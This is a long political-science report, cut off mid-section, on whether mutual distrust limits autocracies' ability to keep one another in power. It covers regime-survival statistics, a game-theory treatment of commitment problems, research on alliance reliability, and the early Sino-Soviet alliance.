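# Distrust among autocracies as a limit on their keeping one another in power

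## What it means for autocracies to keep one another in power

An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the world's countries are dictatorships. V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, classes about half as autocratic, according to 80,000 Hours, a research and careers organisation. Many of these governments help one another stay in power by lending money, selling weapons and surveillance equipment, returning one another's exiles and praising one another's elections. They also spy on one another, quarrel over rank and sometimes do nothing while a partner loses power. Whether that distrust keeps the help from becoming permanent is a question for political science and, now that some of the help consists of AI systems, for AI governance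 too.

Most of this research studies the survival of regimes rather than of individual rulers. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leaders and their policies. Iran has been autocratic for its whole modern history, but by this definition the monarchy of Reza Shah and his son was one regime and the clerical state that replaced it in 1979 is another. *New Data Set* identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years, and the average ruler lasted about half as long.

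Such figures depend on how large a change of rules must be to end a regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, treat smaller changes as the end of a regime and count 925 regimes, while Geddes and her colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes. The 2018 study adds two breaks in the Iranian monarchy, at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the CIA-backed coup of 1953.

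A regime is entrenched when it has secured its rule so well that the usual causes of collapse no longer threaten it. In collective entrenchment, several autocracies make one another's rule last through help, restraint or shared systems. A patron is a stronger state that supports a weaker regime, its client. The patron need not be an autocracy, since both the United States and the Soviet Union kept dictators in office during the Cold War.

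### Help, tacit cooperation and domination

Three quite different things can produce the sight of one autocracy propping up another, and they make different demands on trust.

Autocracies can help one another by agreement, written or not, with each government expecting the other to keep its side. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Gulf monarchies wanted to police their borders together and to punish citizens who criticised any of the region's royal houses. The political scientist Christina Cottiero writes in *Understanding and Interrupting Authoritarian Collaboration* (2024), a review for the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, that the region's absolute monarchs sign few formal treaties but cooperate through secret, cartel-like arrangements. Because these arrangements are secret, researchers have to infer them from patterns of events, so the evidence is thin.

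In tacit cooperation, two governments act in ways that benefit both because each finds it in its own interest. They have made no agreement, so neither has a promise to break. An autocrat may refuse to shelter a neighbour's rebels because he does not want the neighbour to shelter his. He may also copy another government's law against foreign-funded charities, a common practice, without asking permission.

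The third relationship is domination, in which the stronger state decides who governs the weaker one and can punish a refusal. The Soviet Union did this when its troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and installed a new leader. Whether the weaker state's ruler is grateful or resentful matters little while the troops remain. This differs from two regimes keeping each other in power, because the weaker regime lasts as long as the stronger state wants it to.

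IFES defines collaboration as a spectrum. It runs from coordination, where agreements are self-enforcing because neither side gains by leaving, to harder forms of cooperation, where each side has a reason to cheat. Distrust should do the most damage to these harder forms. Cottiero argues that autocrats work together mainly to protect their own hold on power, and much less to spread autocracy. She notes that Chinese aid does not appear to favour autocracies over democracies. An autocrat who helps another in order to stay in power himself will presumably stop when he no longer needs to.

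### How autocratic rulers fall

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik examined the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes of a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them fell. This report sets his counts beside the kinds of outside help that could affect each way of losing power, most of them from Cottiero's catalogue. The pairing is a judgement that neither Svolik nor Cottiero tested.

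| How the ruler lost office | Rulers | Share | Outside help that could bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him (coup) | 205 | 68% | Military training, intelligence, armed intervention |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | Shared surveillance, police cooperation, money, troops |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% | Lenders who set no political conditions, friendly election observers |
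| Assassination | 20 | 7% | Little beyond bodyguards and warnings |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | Weapons, alliance, diplomatic cover |

Foreign help looks most useful against the less common dangers to a dictator. A foreign patron can deter an invader or lend a bankrupt government the money to pay its police. It can do less to prevent a coup, because the plotters are often the officers it trains and arms. Svolik traces the frequency of coups to the fact that no dictatorship has an independent authority that could enforce agreements between the ruler and his domestic allies. A foreign patron might in principle enforce them, but it might equally decide that it prefers the plotters.

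However, a coup against a ruler often leaves his regime in place. Svolik counts Leonid Brezhnev's removal of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 as a coup, and the Communist Party went on governing the Soviet Union for another 27 years. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45 per cent of post-war leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. So a patron that wants a friendly regime next door can tolerate many coups that are disastrous for the ruler. After losing power, 69 per cent of personalist dictators, who control policy and appointments themselves, went into exile or prison or died, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in dominant-party regimes.

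The mix of dangers autocrats face has also changed. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz extended Svolik's series to 2012 and reported, in SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, that the share of autocrats ousted in revolts rose from 4 to 12 per cent after the Cold War, while coups declined. The share reached a quarter from 2010 to 2012, though that period includes the Arab uprisings and the number of cases is small. They think it almost certain, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, that the changed agendas of Western powers after the Cold War helped to reduce coups. If revolts are now a larger part of the danger, foreign help with surveillance and policing addresses more of it than before.

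An autocracy that plans to rely on a partner for decades has to allow for the partner's fall as well as its betrayal. Geddes and her colleagues put the yearly chance of regime failure at about 2 per cent for monarchies, the most durable type, and about 13 per cent for military regimes. If the risk stayed constant, a monarchy would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty years (0.98^50) and a military regime about one chance in a thousand. Two monarchies would both last that long about 13 per cent of the time if their risks were independent. Real risks are neither constant nor independent, and mutual help is meant to lower them together, but the calculation shows how much that help would have to achieve.

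### Caplan on succession

Svolik's counts leave out rulers who die of natural causes, but according to one well-known argument, a ruler's natural death is the moment that matters most. *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in a collection on global catastrophic risks, asks whether a totalitarian regime could last indefinitely. Totalitarian regimes are extreme autocracies that try to remake the people they govern as well as rule them.

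In an extract on Econlib (2005), an economics website, Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule has been brief by nature or by luck. Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years and fell to foreign armies, which plainly might not have happened. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao's. Caplan thinks these regimes softened because the new leaders had learned that people in freer countries lived better. As 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises the point, this gave them both the knowledge of another way to govern and a reason to try it.

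A totalitarian state that kept its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, including foreign science, would fall behind its rivals in technology and arms. Caplan calls this a dilemma. A totalitarian state depends on succession to survive for long, but as long as free countries exist, it must either expose possible successors to foreign influences that undermine their commitment to the system or grow dangerously weak. It would escape the dilemma if a technology solved the problem of succession, for example by keeping the same ruler alive, or if the world moved towards a single government, which would leave no free neighbour to compare with and no rival to fall behind.

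The statistics on dictators' deaths seem to contradict him. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *When Dictators Die* (2016), argue that a ruler's death in office, unlike most other changes of leader, rarely leads to a change of regime. Among all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, the regime lasted through the following year in 87 per cent of cases, against 43 per cent after other kinds of exit, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the Senate chairman, his successor under the constitution, did not take power, and Good Authority, a political science site, described the whole transition as unremarkable. A researcher told Meduza in *A very grim portrait* (2023) that even where one man holds all the power, the regime survives his death about 80 per cent of the time.

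Much of the conflict comes from the two sides measuring different things. The Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao both count as survivals in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's sense, and both are Caplan's chief examples of the effects of succession. He claims that the new leaders rule less totally, which is compatible with their staying in office. One year is also a short window for a process that took the Soviet Union from 1953 to 1991. Some evidence supports Caplan's view that the loss of a ruler affects what follows. Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2009) compared successful and failed assassination attempts, reasoning that chance largely decides between them, and found that killing an autocrat led on average to sustained moves toward democracy. This is compatible with Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's finding, because an assassinated ruler has usually had less time to arrange his succession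 than an ailing old one. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's numbers do weaken any broad version of Caplan's claim, though succession may still be the weak point of total rule without being a serious danger to ordinary autocracy.

### Why the neighbours matter

Caplan argues that how long a regime lasts depends partly on its neighbours. Comparison with free and prosperous neighbours corrupts its heirs, but if it isolates them from the outside world, it risks falling behind armed rivals. If the free neighbours also became autocracies and stayed that way, the comparison would fade even without a world government. The pressure to keep up with rivals would remain, unless the autocracies also agreed to stop competing or, like the three superstates in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, found a form of competition that threatened none of them.

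Keeping one another in power is a less demanding way for autocracies to make their rule permanent than the one writers on the subject usually discuss. 80,000 Hours describes a single totalitarian state that gains control of a large part of the world and then eliminates outside competition, internal resistance and political change. It puts the chance of this below 1 per cent over roughly the next century, using a calculation it calls highly simplified. Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last a thousand more. Both numbers are guesses. A group of autocracies would not have to conquer one another, but each would have to coexist with governments it cannot control.

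There is some historical evidence that autocratic regimes tend to survive or fall together. Geddes and her colleagues link the rise and fall in the numbers of military and dominant-party regimes to Soviet and American sponsorship during the Cold War. Only five of the 16 countries under communist rule in 1988 kept their old regime through the upheaval that followed. The Soviet Union's withdrawal of support is an obvious explanation, but those countries also shared a failing economic system, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish the two causes.

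### The argument from distrust

The case that distrust limits all this can be put in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Lasting collective entrenchment requires regimes to rely on one another for decades.
2. Such reliance needs believable promises or some means of enforcement.
3. Autocracies supply neither, because they compete for rank, desert costly clients and fear dependence.
4. Shared AI systems raise the price of misplaced trust.

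Therefore distrust limits collective entrenchment.

The first premise depends on a distinction between reliance and help. A government that buys a shipment of rifles from a partner has had help, while one that runs its police databases on a partner's servers relies on that partner every day. If autocracies can get what they need from occasional help, copied methods and restraint, the first premise is false and the rest of the argument does not apply. The second premise holds for bargains that one side would later benefit from breaking, but not for arrangements that enforce themselves, so much depends on how many autocrats are kept in office by such arrangements.

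The third premise is empirical, and the evidence has led scholars to opposite conclusions. Researchers long took autocracies to be poor cooperators. Cottiero reports growing evidence that they cooperate consistently, and that regimes in international organisations with an autocratic majority tend to last longer, though durable regimes may simply be more likely to join. The premise also requires autocracies to desert their clients often or predictably enough to change what those clients are willing to rely on. Occasional desertions would not be enough, since democracies also desert their clients.

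The fourth premise concerns shared AI systems, in which one regime relies on an AI model, computing hardware or data that another supplies, hosts or co-owns. It rests on the technical claim that the supplier could misuse such a system in ways the recipient would struggle to detect. AI might also have the opposite effect. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have argued that it could keep institutions and agreements stable for a very long time.

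Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion covers only autocracies that keep one another in power by relying on each other. A patron that dominates its client by force needs little trust from it, and neighbours who leave each other alone need hardly any. The word "limits" is also vague, since distrust could make autocratic partnerships rarer, shorter or shallower. A shallow partnership that lasted fifty years might be enough to keep all its members in power.

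## Why autocrats find it hard to believe each other's promises

Suppose one autocrat promises to send another troops if a revolt breaks out in the other's capital. Both want the promise, because it lets the recipient govern with less fear of his own people and requires nothing of the promiser until a revolt comes. If one does come, though, sending troops is expensive, the rebels may win anyway, and a victorious rebel government would hold the intervention against him. The promiser would then do better to find an excuse. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which someone has reason to make a promise but will later gain by breaking it, and nobody can force him to keep it.

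Autocrats doubt each other's promises mainly because the promiser may want something different years later, even if he is sincere now and the recipient knows it. In a country with working courts, a bank will lend to a stranger for thirty years because a judge will enforce the mortgage. The International Court of Justice can rule against a government, but it has no police to carry out the ruling. Svolik found that dictators and their own allies also lack anyone to enforce their promises to each other. Between states, however, democracies have this problem as much as autocracies do, so the argument from distrust must also claim that autocracies have fewer substitutes for a court.

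One substitute is to commit resources early. *Executive Decision-making Constraint and Alliance Institutionalization*, a master's thesis (Parowczenko 2016), lists integrated commands, troops stationed abroad and technology transfers as ways a state can do this to show that it means to stay in an alliance. A leader can also make a pledge so public that backing down would hurt him at home. Governments that expect to deal with each other for years can threaten to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats.

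### Abandonment and entrapment

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, wrote in 1984 that without enforcement, each ally fears abandonment, in which the other changes sides or fails to help in a crisis. Each also fears entrapment, in which it is dragged into a fight over interests that only its partner has.

Snyder's main point was that relieving one fear worsens the other. A government that worries about losing an ally will try to look loyal by making firmer pledges and taking the ally's side in quarrels. The ally, now sure of support, can provoke its enemies more freely, which brings the loyal government closer to a war it does not want. If the government makes its pledges vaguer instead, the ally begins to doubt them and may look for another protector. In July 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia partly for fear of losing its only dependable ally among the great powers,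 and that backing helped to turn a Balkan quarrel into a European war. China and the Soviet Union, allies by treaty from 1950, later had both fears.

Which fear dominates depends largely on which ally needs the other more. The more dependent ally worries more about abandonment and so gives way more often, while the stronger one can be vague. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* points out that a treaty with an unreliable ally may leave a state more exposed than it was before. A state that counts on help may have armed itself less, or taken risks it would otherwise have avoided.

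For autocrats, both fears extend to domestic politics. *Security ties between autocracies* (Mokry, 2026) draws on an older argument that vulnerable rulers choose foreign partners mainly by who is most likely to keep them in office. A ruler abandoned by such a partner may lose his freedom or his life as well as a war. The patron risks being entrapped in its partner's domestic politics, since it may have to choose between paying for repression in a country it cares little about and losing its investment there.

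Leppo, in *Abandonment and Entrapment Within Military Alliances*, argues that governments try to manage the two fears by adjusting how precisely a treaty defines the events that trigger it and how far it integrates the two armies. A precise trigger ("if a third state invades") protects a government from being drawn into a partner's reckless wars, but it doesn't help a ruler threatened by a coup. *Alliance Risk Tolerance and Regime Type*, a thesis on treaty texts from 1950 to 1992, found partial support for the idea that autocracies accept more alliance risk in their treaties than democracies do.

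### When repetition can replace a court

Game theorists describe the temptation to cheat with the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two neighbouring autocracies might each decide every year whether to hand over the other's exiled plotters or secretly finance them. If both hand them over, each gets a reward, R. If both finance them, each gets a lower payoff, P. If only one finances them, it gets the highest payoff, T, for temptation, and its neighbour gets the lowest, S. In a single round, each does better by financing plotters whatever the other does, so both end up with P although both would have preferred R.

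If the game repeats, betrayal has a later cost. Suppose each government cooperates until the other betrays it and then never cooperates again. Let w be the weight that a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. A government that always cooperates gets

R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

One that betrays gets T once and P in every year afterwards:

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w).

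Cooperation is worth keeping up if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − w) gives R ≥ T(1 − w) + wP, and rearranging gives the condition:

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The weight w combines a government's impatience with the chance that the relationship will last another year. Suppose a government values next year's benefits at 95 per cent of this year's and sees a 95 per cent chance that the relationship will survive the year. Its w is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. With the invented payoffs T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. The government's w is well above this, so cooperation holds. If a rival power then offers a large sum for the neighbour's military secrets, raising T to 41, the threshold becomes 38/40, or 0.95, and cooperation fails. Over the whole future, loyalty is worth about 30.8 to this government, while betrayal is worth about 14.3 when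 T is 5 and 50.3 when T is 41.

The government is equally patient in both cases and would have stayed loyal at any temptation up to about 21.5. A partnership can therefore run smoothly for decades only because nobody has made a large enough offer, and its record would be weak evidence of what would happen if somebody did.

Regimes' chances of survival also matter. The same formula can include Geddes and colleagues' yearly failure rates, about 2 per cent for monarchies and 13 per cent for military regimes, if we assume that the relationship ends when either regime falls. With the same 0.95 discount, w is about 0.91 for two monarchies and 0.72 for two military regimes. With R = 3 and P = 1, the monarchies would keep their promises until the temptation to break them reached nearly 24, while the military regimes would break theirs at just over 8. Autocracies that expect to fall soon have less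 reason to keep promises, and weak regimes most need their partners to keep theirs.

Secrecy also makes cooperation harder to sustain. The formula applies when the victim discovers a betrayal within a year. If the traitor can hide it for k years and collect T in each of them, the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the modest temptation of 5 and w at 0.9025, cooperation survives if a betrayal can stay hidden for six years but not for seven.

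None of these conditions includes S, the payoff to a government that stays loyal while its partner cheats, because they assume that each side knows the other is playing the same strategy. A government that is unsure of its partner's strategy has to weigh S. Suppose it thinks its partner may always betray. With S at 0 and T at 5, it should try cooperating if it sees even a 6 per cent chance that its partner is trustworthy, since one bad year does little harm. If S were −100, because the betrayal could bring the regime down, it would need to be 86 per cent sure. The claim that shared AI systems make misplaced trust more dangerous is in effect a claim that they lower S.

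Even when every condition holds, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If both governments expect betrayal, each does best by betraying the other, so two regimes with a bad history can keep doing so even though they could both do better by cooperating. The threat never to cooperate again is also rather hard to believe from a regime that badly needs its neighbour.

In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, foreign governments punish only the leader who cheated, by refusing to deal with him until he leaves office. Citizens then have a reason to remove him if doing so is less of a burden than losing the cooperation. In an autocracy that burden is usually heavy, so the punishment may last as long as the ruler does, and he has less to fear at home from provoking it.

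### Reasons to doubt an autocrat, and to believe him

The usual reasons for doubting an autocrat's promises are that autocracies lack independent courts, make decisions in secret, and tie policy to one man, whose successor can reverse it. An independent court can hold a government to a contract it would like to escape, which gives a foreign lender some protection, but an autocrat can usually tell the court what to decide. Secrecy hides honest intentions as well as preparations for betrayal, so even a faithful partner has trouble proving that he can be trusted.

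Anwar Sadat of Egypt signed a fifteen-year treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union in 1971 and cancelled it himself in 1976. Iran's revolutionaries took the country out of the Central Treaty Organization, an anti-Soviet alliance that the Shah had joined, within weeks of overthrowing him. Egypt's ruler changed his mind and Iran's regime changed, and it is hard to see what wording could have held either country to its treaty.

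Some of the same features can make autocratic promises stronger. Autocracies have few veto players, such as legislatures or coalition partners, whose agreement a government needs before it can change policy. A ruler can therefore sign quickly and carry out an unpopular bargain that a parliament might block. *Democracies and Autocracies in Regional Integration*, a book chapter on regional organisations, cites research by Beth Simmons in which democracies complied less well than autocracies with the rules of the International Monetary Fund. It also observes that a decision which needs few people's agreement is as easy to undo as to make. Having few veto players therefore helps a ruler keep a promise that others at home resist, but also makes it easier for him to break one if he changes his mind.

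Some autocrats stay in power long enough that they can judge each other's promises by a long record. Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, for example, have dealt with each other as heads of state since 2013. But the average autocrat stays in office for about seven years, less than the eight an American president serves in two full terms.

Foreigners also have some reason to believe a ruler's promises when elites at home, such as a politburo, can dismiss him for embarrassing the country by breaking his word. Scholars call such domestic punishment an audience cost, and they long assumed that only democracies imposed much of it.

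Parowczenko reasons that two unconstrained rulers may be unable to reassure each other even by paying in advance, because each would fear that the other would take the payment and leave. She tested her wider theory on bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001, expecting a weakly constrained ruler to pay most when his partner was tightly constrained. She found only tenuous support for it, so her reasoning about pairs of unconstrained rulers remains plausible but unconfirmed. The members' relative power and the threats around them seemed to explain more than any need to prove commitment.

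According to the chapter on regional integration, whether an autocrat would keep his promises to a regional organisation depends on how much he relies on the other members and how far domestic groups constrain him. This applies to working organisations, not those that exist only to hold summits and give speeches.

| Dependence on partners | Domestic constraints on the ruler | When his commitment is credible |
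|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Only if one side clearly dominates the other |
| High | High | Briefly, while he needs help to survive |
| Low | High | For shared rhetoric, and for security help during a rebellion |
| Low | Low | For narrow, useful agreements that cannot grow |

The second row matters most here, because it describes a ruler who joins an organisation to stay in power. If the help works, he grows strong enough to do without it and no longer has a reason to keep his side of the bargain. The chapter's prediction is that this "survival integration" will decay as soon as it succeeds. This and its other predictions are hypotheses, derived from the assumption that an autocrat puts his own survival above every other gain. They suggest that help between autocracies will tend to be either narrow or unequal.

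### What the treaty records show

Earlier studies suggested that allies joined a partner's war only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) objected in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* that many treaties apply only in particular circumstances, so an ally that stays out of a war may not have broken its promise. For example, Italy stayed neutral in August 1914 on the ground that its treaty with Germany and Austria-Hungary covered only defensive wars. A count of whether allies fought would record this as a failure, although Italy had at least an arguable case until it attacked Austria-Hungary the next year.

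Brett Ashley Leeds, a political scientist at Rice University, then compared what states had promised with what they did in war. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, used data on commitments between 1816 and 1944 and found that states fulfilled about 75 per cent of them. She argued that states rarely sign alliances they intend to break, because alliances are burdensome to form, and that violations should therefore come from changes after the signing or from states that lose little by breaking their word. Consistent with this, changes in a state's power or in how it made policy strongly predicted violation, and nondemocracies and major powers broke treaties more often than other states.

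That result gives the argument from distrust only limited support. If nondemocracies made three quarters of the commitments, which seems reasonable for the period, and democracies never broke one, autocracies would still have kept two thirds of theirs. The record of wars may also understate reliability, because aggressors prefer to attack states whose allies look unlikely to fight, as the political scientist Alastair Smith pointed out in the 1990s. The data end in 1944, so they do not cover nuclear weapons, the communist bloc or most of the dictatorships that political scientists now study.

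Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in 2004. They argued that democracies may be less reliable allies, because elections keep replacing leaders and because a public that liked a promise in peacetime may dislike the war it leads to. They looked at whether allies intervened once fighting had begun, and found that democracies honoured their commitments less often. Part of the conflict with Leeds probably comes from measurement, since she checked behaviour against the specific obligations in each treaty. If democracies sign narrower treaties, simply counting interventions will make them look unfaithful when they have only promised less. A dictator deciding whom to rely on might still prefer this cruder measure, because he wants to know whether help will arrive.

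Gartzke and Gleditsch's argument about turnover implies that new leaders should disrupt democratic alliances most. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested a similar claim. They examined whether governments ended bilateral alliances early after a new leader took office with support from different domestic groups than the previous leader. In data from 1919 to 2001, such changes made early termination more likely in nondemocracies and had no effect in democracies. This result weakens Gartzke and Gleditsch's explanation more than their finding, because they were concerned with behaviour in a war and the study measured the ending of treaties in general.

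Research on trade disputes supports this. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a change of leader in an autocracy greatly raised the risk of a dispute at the World Trade Organization. In democracies, a change of leader did not raise the rate of disputes and may have lowered it, though democratic leaders were more likely to start disputes in general.

More recent work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the comparison to votes in the United Nations General Assembly and to economic sanctions. In both, as in alliances, democracies changed policy less than autocracies when a leader with different supporters took over. On trade, however, both kinds of government became more likely to change policy after such a change of leader. Earlier research had found that trade fell sharply after a change of ruler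 in autocracies and hardly moved in democracies, so the evidence on trade is unsettled. The 2022 book is a follow-up by two of the three scholars who wrote the 2009 article, so it is weaker confirmation than an independent test.

*A certain gamble* (2023) examines what makes rivals stop distrusting each other. Previous research linked the end of rivalries to new leaders or new supporting coalitions. The 2023 article argues that a new leader may well adopt friendlier policies, but that only a change in a rival's governing institutions should end the rivalry. If this is right, a friendly successor in a neighbouring autocracy is a weak reason to trust it, since the same system could just as easily produce a hostile leader.

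Most of these studies compare how autocracies and democracies treat partners of every kind. The results show that autocratic promises are somewhat weaker on average. But the argument from distrust is about how autocracies treat one another, and a dictator who cheats a democracy might still keep promises to another dictator. How much weaker promises are between two autocracies is still largely unknown.

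### Ruling parties and personalist rulers

Averages for "autocracies" may also hide important differences among them. In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks challenged the belief that democracies are better at making credible threats. She argued that an autocrat faces audience costs, meaning punishment at home for backing down, if members of his elite are able and motivated to remove him and foreigners can see that they are.

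Her example of an exposed ruler was Khrushchev. He did not control the KGB, which kept him from learning of the plot against him, and nearly all the top officials kept their jobs when he fell in 1964, so removing him was fairly safe. The Argentine junta ousted three of its own presidents between 1976 and 1983. Kim Il Sung, by contrast, once purged 17 of the 26 members of North Korea's Politburo, and nobody abroad had reason to think that a colleague could punish him.

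Weeks tested this on international disputes between 1946 and 1999 in which one state threatened or used force against another. She took the absence of a forceful response as a sign that the target had believed the threat. She separated autocracies by type, using Geddes's classification, and controlled for relative power, shared borders, alliances and what the dispute was about. She estimated that targets responded with force about 27 per cent of the time when the threat came from a democracy, a single-party regime or a monarchy run by a ruling family. The estimates were 37 per cent for military regimes, 44 per cent for new democracies and 48 per cent for personalist regimes, though the figure for military regimes was not reliably different from the one for democracies. The results held when she left out states with many disputes, such as the Soviet Union, China and North Korea.

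Extending Weeks's argument from threats to promises is an inference. Even with threats, a target that gives way may be responding to something other than the leader's reputation at home. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued in 2012 that the standard data on disputes are poorly suited to testing this, because many of the incidents contain no real threat. Still, the mechanism should apply to promises at least as well, since elites who would punish a leader for an empty threat have a similar reason to punish him for a broken pledge.

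Two other findings point in the same direction. Work by Michaela Mattes and a co-author, cited in the chapter on regional integration, suggests that autocracies with stronger institutions tend to cooperate and those with weaker ones tend not to. *Credible Autocracies*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, found that two party-dominant regimes come into armed conflict about as rarely as two democracies do. It attributes this to power-sharing, which keeps a dictator's promises to his own insiders believable, and supports the explanation by comparing the same countries under different types of regime. This is among the few results about pairs of autocracies, but it concerns armed conflict, and two regimes can stay at peace for decades without helping each other stay in power.

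The evidence that personalist rulers are poor partners is stronger than the evidence that autocracies in general are. In several of these studies, party regimes look nearly as credible as democracies. Personalist rulers also have reason to value the future less, because a ruler who expects exile, prison or death after losing power will take almost any bargain that keeps him in office this year. The most important autocratic partnership today is between China, a party regime, and Putin's Russia, which most scholars class as personalist. If Xi continues to concentrate power in his own hands, China will come to resemble the less credible personalist type, whatever the party's formal rules are.

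### Promises that never reach a treaty

Almost all the alliance research relies on written treaties, and autocracies often avoid writing things down. The Gulf monarchies' secret arrangements would not appear in a database of alliances. China says its policy is to have no allies, and its only formal defence pact is the one it signed with North Korea in 1961. Its cooperation with Russia goes well beyond what many treaties require but barely shows up in such data.

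A study of broken treaties will miss an autocrat who quietly stops giving help he never promised in writing. The treaties that do exist may also be unusual, because rulers may put in writing only what they were sure to do anyway, or what they want an enemy to notice. Mokry adds that autocracies may choose informal arrangements so that they can deny them, avoid scrutiny at home and change their scope later. All three are useful to a ruler who expects to want a way out, but must be much less attractive to his partner.

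Mokry tried to measure such cooperation directly by counting sustained security contacts between China and ten other autocracies from 2019 to 2024, using Chinese government sites, newspapers and news databases. One of her measures was a continuity rate, the number of years in which a type of contact took place divided by the years between its first and last occurrence. Annual talks over a decade score 1, and talks every other year score 0.5. China's ties with Russia were by far the deepest and most durable, while its ties with the others were more selective and uneven.

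Regular contact is a reasonable sign that both sides find a relationship useful, but it cannot show what either would do in a crisis where helping required sacrifice. Mokry also found that China gave regime security support, meaning help with suppressing opposition, controlling the population and preventing a change of leader, to only a few partners. This is the kind of help most relevant to keeping one another in power, but it is also the kind governments are most likely to hide, so the low count may reflect secrecy as well as caution.

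## Rivalry within an alliance: China and the Soviet Union, 1950–1969

China and the Soviet Union had advantages that few autocratic allies have had. They shared a doctrine, an enemy and a written defence treaty, and in 1957 the Soviet government agreed to teach the Chinese how to build an atomic bomb. In 1969 their troops fought each other over a river island. Enough of both governments' papers have since become public to show what their leaders told each other about ownership, command and secrets.

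### What the Soviet Union gave

Mao Zedong spent two months in Moscow before the two governments signed their treaty of alliance on 14 February 1950. Each promised that if a third country attacked the other, it would help "with all means at its disposal". In *Between Aid and Restriction*, Shen and Xia (2012) think this wording deliberately alluded to Soviet nuclear weapons, which Stalin had shown off to Mao with a film of the first Soviet test. Stalin also lent China 300 million dollars. In return he kept a sphere of influence in Manchuria and Xinjiang, where the allies agreed to bar citizens of other countries from living, and got four jointly owned companies, in aviation, oil, metals and shipbuilding.

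Mao believed that the Soviets began to trust him only when Chinese troops entered the Korean War in 1950. Aid grew quickly after that. Stalin's government took on 141 industrial projects in China, and Nikita Khrushchev, who emerged as leader after Stalin's death in 1953, raised the number to 156. Khrushchev also wound up the four joint companies and returned the naval base at Port Arthur. By 1958, according to *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* (Pantsov and Pivovarov 2024), 2,419 Soviet specialists were working in China and several thousand Chinese were studying in the Soviet Union. That May the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, asked for help with 48 more projects, worth almost 400 million roubles.

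Khrushchev extended the aid to nuclear energy in 1954 and to nuclear weapons in 1957, both times when his support at home was weak. According to a Wilson Center blog, he had hesitated at first because sharing the technology could have eroded Soviet military superiority within the socialist bloc. In June 1957 a group of senior colleagues tried to remove him. He survived, and in early July he sent Anastas Mikoyan, another member of the leadership, to ask what Mao thought of the attempt. Mao backed him. On 22 July the chief Soviet adviser in China announced that Moscow was willing to help with advanced weapons, which the Chinese had been requesting for a year with little success.

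Shen and Xia conclude that Khrushchev was repaying a political debt. They infer this largely from the timing, which is striking. If they are right, the weapons aid depended on a need that would disappear once Khrushchev was secure. The commitment problem should cause such bargains to decay in roughly this way.

In the agreement of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and the uranium gas to start up the enrichment plant. It would also supply sample missiles and help design a test site. Mikhail Pervukhin, who negotiated for the Soviet side, told the Chinese delegation that his government had never offered anyone such an agreement before.

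Soviet leaders limited what their experts could teach the Chinese. Each bomb specialist could lecture only on the part of the 1951 Soviet design that he had worked on, and the Soviet government rejected a proposal to share a more advanced device. In 1959 the commander of the Soviet rocket forces told a general leaving for China to discuss only the equipment already delivered, and to telephone from the embassy if he was in doubt. Other advisers never learned what they were allowed to disclose, and some, fearing punishment, told the Chinese only what had already appeared in newspapers. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's weapons programme, thought that the Soviets meant to stay well ahead and were passing on third-rate or outdated equipment. The R-2 missile they supplied had already left Soviet service, although one of China's leading rocket scientists defended it as a teaching tool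 that would save his engineers much wasted effort.

### The radio station

On 18 April 1958 the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, wrote to his Chinese counterpart, Peng Dehuai, about the Soviet navy's need to command its submarines in the Pacific. He proposed that the two countries build a powerful long-wave transmitter and a receiving station in China by 1962. The Soviet Union would pay 70 per cent of the cost and China 30 per cent.

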